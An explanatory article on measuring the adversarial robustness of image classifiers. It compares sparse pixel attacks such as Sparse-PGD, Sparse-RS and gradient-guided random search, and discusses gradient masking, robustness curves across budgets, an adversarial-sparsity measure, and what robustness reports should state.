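|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained (Cui) | 20 | 9.1% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sparse-trained | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sparse-trained with TRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
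| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, XCiT | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

On the two sparse-trained models, the Sparse-PGD runs left 75% to 84% of images unbroken, compared with 35% to 61% for Sparse-RS. Using only Sparse-PGD would have overstated the first model's accuracy by at least 40 points. On XCiT, an ImageNet transformer trained against L-infinity changes, Sparse-PGD broke more images than Sparse-RS, and using only Sparse-RS would have overstated accuracy by at least ten points.

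Sparse-RS succeeds without gradients because it keeps the changes that help. In the paper's example, an attacker can change 20 pixels of a 1,024-pixel image and needs at least ten of them to be among the 50 that help. A random set of 20 meets that requirement at most once in about 70 million tries. Swapping one random pixel at a time, and keeping only the swaps that help, meets it in about 300 steps on average.

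### Gradient-guided Random Search

Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the attack in the last column of the table, combines gradient proposals with Sparse-RS's rule for accepting them. It starts with k random pixels in random colours and repeats these steps:

1. Use the gradient to predict how much each unused pixel would help, and how much each selected pixel is helping now.
2. Draw some unused pixels at random, favouring those with high predictions. Draw the same number of selected pixels to remove, favouring those that seem to help least.
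3. Set each new pixel to the extreme colour that the gradient's sign recommends.
4. Run the model on the result and keep the swap only if it reduces the correct class's lead.
5. After a rejected swap, leave those pixels out of further proposals until the attack accepts another swap or runs out of candidates.

A temperature T controls how closely the draws follow the predictions. A pixel whose score is z standard deviations above average gets a weight of exp(z/T). GRS uses T = 4 for adding pixels, so a pixel two standard deviations above average is about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. It uses T = 1 for removing pixels, which raises that ratio to 7.4. Predictions about pixels already in use were more reliable on most of the models, so the attack can follow them more closely.

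The main comparison had 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. In 17 of them, GRS was stronger than the combined test or within one percentage point of it, and in eight it was significantly stronger. The exception was the L2-trained model in the table, where GRS left 6.4% accuracy and the combined test left 4.7%. GRS also needs three units of computation per image, compared with up to seven, and ran 3.7 to 5 times as fast as the three other attacks on CIFAR-10.

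Checking each proposal before accepting it made by far the largest difference. When GRS accepted every proposal, as Sparse-PGD does, accuracy on XCiT rose from 26.4% to 43.7%. On the sparse-trained TRADES model, it rose from 58.0% to 87.2%, which would have made the model look almost perfectly robust.

GRS still misses some successful changes, though. On XCiT, it broke 50 images that the combined test missed, while the combined test broke 30 that GRS missed. Counting the successes of both lowers accuracy to 23.4%. GRS probably misses more on the sparse-trained TRADES model. Zhong and Liu's two 3 × 3 patches left what appears to be the same model with 46.7% accuracy, 11 points lower than GRS did, even though GRS could change more pixels. The two tests used different images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so GRS probably missed successful changes on roughly a tenth of the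 images. Matching the standard test is therefore weak evidence that an attack is close to the worst case.

### How gradient masking inflates a score

Gradient masking occurs when successful perturbations exist but a model's gradients do not lead attacks to them. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes it as a failure in which defences look strong because they hide gradients without removing the underlying weakness. The gradients may be zero, as in the overconfident model described earlier, or point the wrong way.

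The sparse-trained models are an example of the second kind. The GRS paper paused the search partway and tested whether each unused pixel helped as much as the gradient predicted. On nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the rank correlation between predicted and actual benefit was weakly positive, between 0.11 and 0.28. On the two sparse-trained models it was −0.24 and −0.17, so pixels with a high predicted benefit tended to help less than average.

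Part of the problem is that a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while an uncapped pixel can change a lot. Suppose changing one grey coordinate by v changes the correct class's lead by −0.5v + 4v². At v = 0, the gradient is −0.5, so raising the coordinate by 0.5 would reduce the lead by 0.25 if the slope stayed constant. Instead, the lead rises by 0.75 because the 4v² term adds 1.

The paper gives a general bound for this error. If λ limits how fast the gradient changes as one pixel's colours change, and v lists the changes to those colours:

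|actual change in the lead − predicted change| ≤ λ‖v‖² / 2

The right side is at most 1.5λ for an uncapped colour pixel. A cap of 4/255 makes the largest possible change per coordinate about 64 times smaller, but makes the bound about 4,000 times smaller because v is squared. This may be one reason gradients work much better for faint changes than for recoloured pixels.

Training may have made the gradients worse. Zhong and Liu trained these models against Sparse-PGD, and misleading gradients lower the training loss by making that attack fail. This would explain why Sparse-PGD did so badly against them, though nobody has tested it directly. The models also gained some real robustness, since the ordinary model keeps almost no accuracy with 20 pixels changed. It is less clear why GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on the TRADES model when none of the paper's measurements of single moves suggested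 that the gradient would help.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses several common checks for masking. Accuracy should fall as the attack gets more steps or a larger ε, and white-box attacks should do better than black-box ones. The sparse-trained TRADES model fails the white-box check because black-box Sparse-RS beats white-box Sparse-PGD by 19 points, so the gradient search must have missed many perturbations.

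Passing these checks proves much less. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs at random nearby points. SPSA was weaker than PGD on all but one type of model, and the paper concludes that the others have no gradient masking. That conclusion seems too strong, because SPSA may follow the same misleading gradients as PGD. SPSA also used only 16 or 32 samples per estimate, so it could be weaker than a PGD attack that was itself failing.

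Running the same attack for longer also does not establish how robust a model is. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports results for CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. A model trained with GAT had 54.8% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 53.3% under 50 steps with ten restarts, so the attack seemed close to its limit, but AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 48.0%.

A weak attack can make a new method look useful when it isn't. When You and Lee added their loss function to one fast training method, accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 53.4% to 54.0%, but accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed (48.41% before, 48.35% after). With most of the other methods they tried, accuracy also improved under AutoAttack.

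### The whole curve over budgets

Even a perfect attack at one ε gives only one point on a curve. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest successful change to each image instead of using a fixed budget. If d(x) is the size of that change, or zero for an image the model already gets wrong, robust accuracy at any budget is:

R(ε) = share of images with d(x) > ε

Suppose the smallest successful changes to five images are 2, 3, 5, 9 and 12 colour steps of 1/255. One set of attacks then gives accuracies of 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 10/255. Real attacks may return a larger change than necessary, so a measured curve is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

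Scionis and colleagues tested groups of such attacks on 30 robust models under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity limits. One of the attacks adapts PGD by shrinking the allowed radius after a success and expanding it after a failure. An algorithm built each group by repeatedly adding the attack that improved the results most per model query. At the usual fixed budgets, the largest groups matched or beat AutoAttack on 29 models under L2 and 20 under L1, but on only 13 under L-infinity. AutoAttack therefore remains slightly better for a single L-infinity score.

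The curves show how much rankings depend on the chosen budget. Across the L2 budgets tested, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models swap places above the standard L-infinity budget of 4/255, so most of the L-infinity changes evidently happened below it. Accuracy on unaltered images matters more at small budgets, which may explain many of these changes.

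Each curve is also reduced to one number, which is the area under it divided by the area for a hypothetical model that does as well on every image as the best tested model. Because this number is an average, it does not show whether a model is strong at small budgets or large ones. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under the L-infinity limit ranked in the bottom half under the other three limits.

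The sparse-trained TRADES model came first under L0. Its exact score is doubtful, since the L0 attacks all use gradients and the evaluation relies mainly on σ-zero. In the GRS tests, this kind of model kept 85.8% accuracy against σ-zero at 20 pixels, but only 58.0% against GRS. Its first place is probably still correct, because other models do much worse against sparse attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks cannot reliably evaluate defences with masked gradients.

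One suggested shortcut for choosing between two models is to reject the new model if a cheap test of it already gives a lower curve than a thorough test of the old one, because further attacks can only lower the new model's curve. This is sensible when both models face the same set of attacks, but it doesn't prove which model is more robust. Both curves are upper bounds, and a better attack might lower the old model's curve below the new one's.

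### How common successful perturbations are

An image lowers robust accuracy by the same amount whether one allowed perturbation succeeds or billions do. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, propose a measure called adversarial sparsity to distinguish these cases. Here "sparsity" refers to how rare successful perturbations are, not how few pixels they change.

For an L-infinity budget, they consider perturbations that move every coordinate by exactly +ε or −ε. The calculation for one image works as follows:

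1. Choose a random sign for every coordinate and put the coordinates in a random order.
2. Let the attacker change the perturbation at only the first m coordinates in that order. The rest keep their random signs.
3. Find the smallest m at which PGD succeeds, then average it over about 100 random draws.

A higher value means the attacker needs more freedom. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinary model averaged 56.8 out of 3,072 coordinates, while adversarially trained models averaged 202 to 277. With m free coordinates, the attacker can choose among 2ᵐ sign patterns. If successful patterns were scattered evenly, a value of 57 would mean roughly one pattern in 2⁵⁷, or 10¹⁷, succeeds. This helps explain why random noise is a poor attack even on an undefended model.

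Successful patterns need not be scattered evenly. Suppose an attack succeeds whenever one particular coordinate increases, so that half of all patterns succeed. A random draw gives that coordinate the right sign half the time, and then m = 0. Otherwise, the attacker needs about 1,536 free coordinates on average before that one is among them. The measure therefore averages about 768, which would wrongly suggest that successful perturbations are rarer than for any of the trained models.

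The measure can also fall when a model improves, because Olivier and Raj average only over images on which the attack succeeds. For example, a model might resist attacks on 40 of 100 images, while half of the other 60 have a value of 300 and half have 150, for an average of 225. If a better model also resists attacks on the 30 images with a value of 300, robust accuracy rises to 70% but the average drops to 150. Something similar probably happened in their tests, where the model with the highest robust accuracy, 65.8%, had the lowest value of any adversarially trained model, 202.

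The measure is more informative for models with no robust accuracy. Compressing images as JPEGs before classifying them left accuracy under strong attacks at zero, but raised the measure from 56.8 to 80.9. Olivier and Raj infer that compression not only obscures gradients but also removes some successful perturbations. This could help against an attacker with little control over the perturbation, but it doesn't protect against a white-box attacker with a good search. Olivier and Raj still recommend robust accuracy as the main measure.

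You and Lee later used the measure at budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 and found that their loss function raised it for every training method. FGSM-RS, one of the methods they list, lost almost five points of accuracy under AutoAttack with the new loss. If the comparison included FGSM-RS, more images became vulnerable with that method, even though successful perturbations became rarer on the images that remained vulnerable.

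### What a report has to state

A robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without five pieces of information. The last column gives them for the XCiT result above.

| Item | What to state | XCiT example |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | the number of pixels or the region's size and shape, the image resolution, and whether k counts pixels or coordinates | up to 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image |
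| Cap | the value of ε and the colour scale it applies to, or that there is no cap | none, so any valid colour |
| Location search | who chooses the location, and how many positions the attack tries | the attacker chooses, with a new choice at each step |
| Attacker's knowledge | access to weights, scores or labels, and whether the attacker knows about any defence | weights and gradients |
| Attack strength | the attacks, their steps and restarts, and a gradient-free comparison | GRS with 10,000 steps: 26.4%; combined with Sparse-AutoAttack: 23.4% |

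The attacker's knowledge matters most for defences that alter or reject images, as attacks on early patch defences showed. A certified result depends on the type of proof and its probability of error, not on the attack's strength or the attacker's knowledge.

A robustness score should be reported with the number of test images and the model's accuracy without an attack. The XCiT test used 1,000 images, so its 26.4% score has a sampling error of about 2.7 points either way. Some papers count attack success only on images the model classified correctly without an attack. If a model correctly classifies 80% of unaltered images and an attack makes it misclassify half of those, the success rate is 50% and robust accuracy is 40%.
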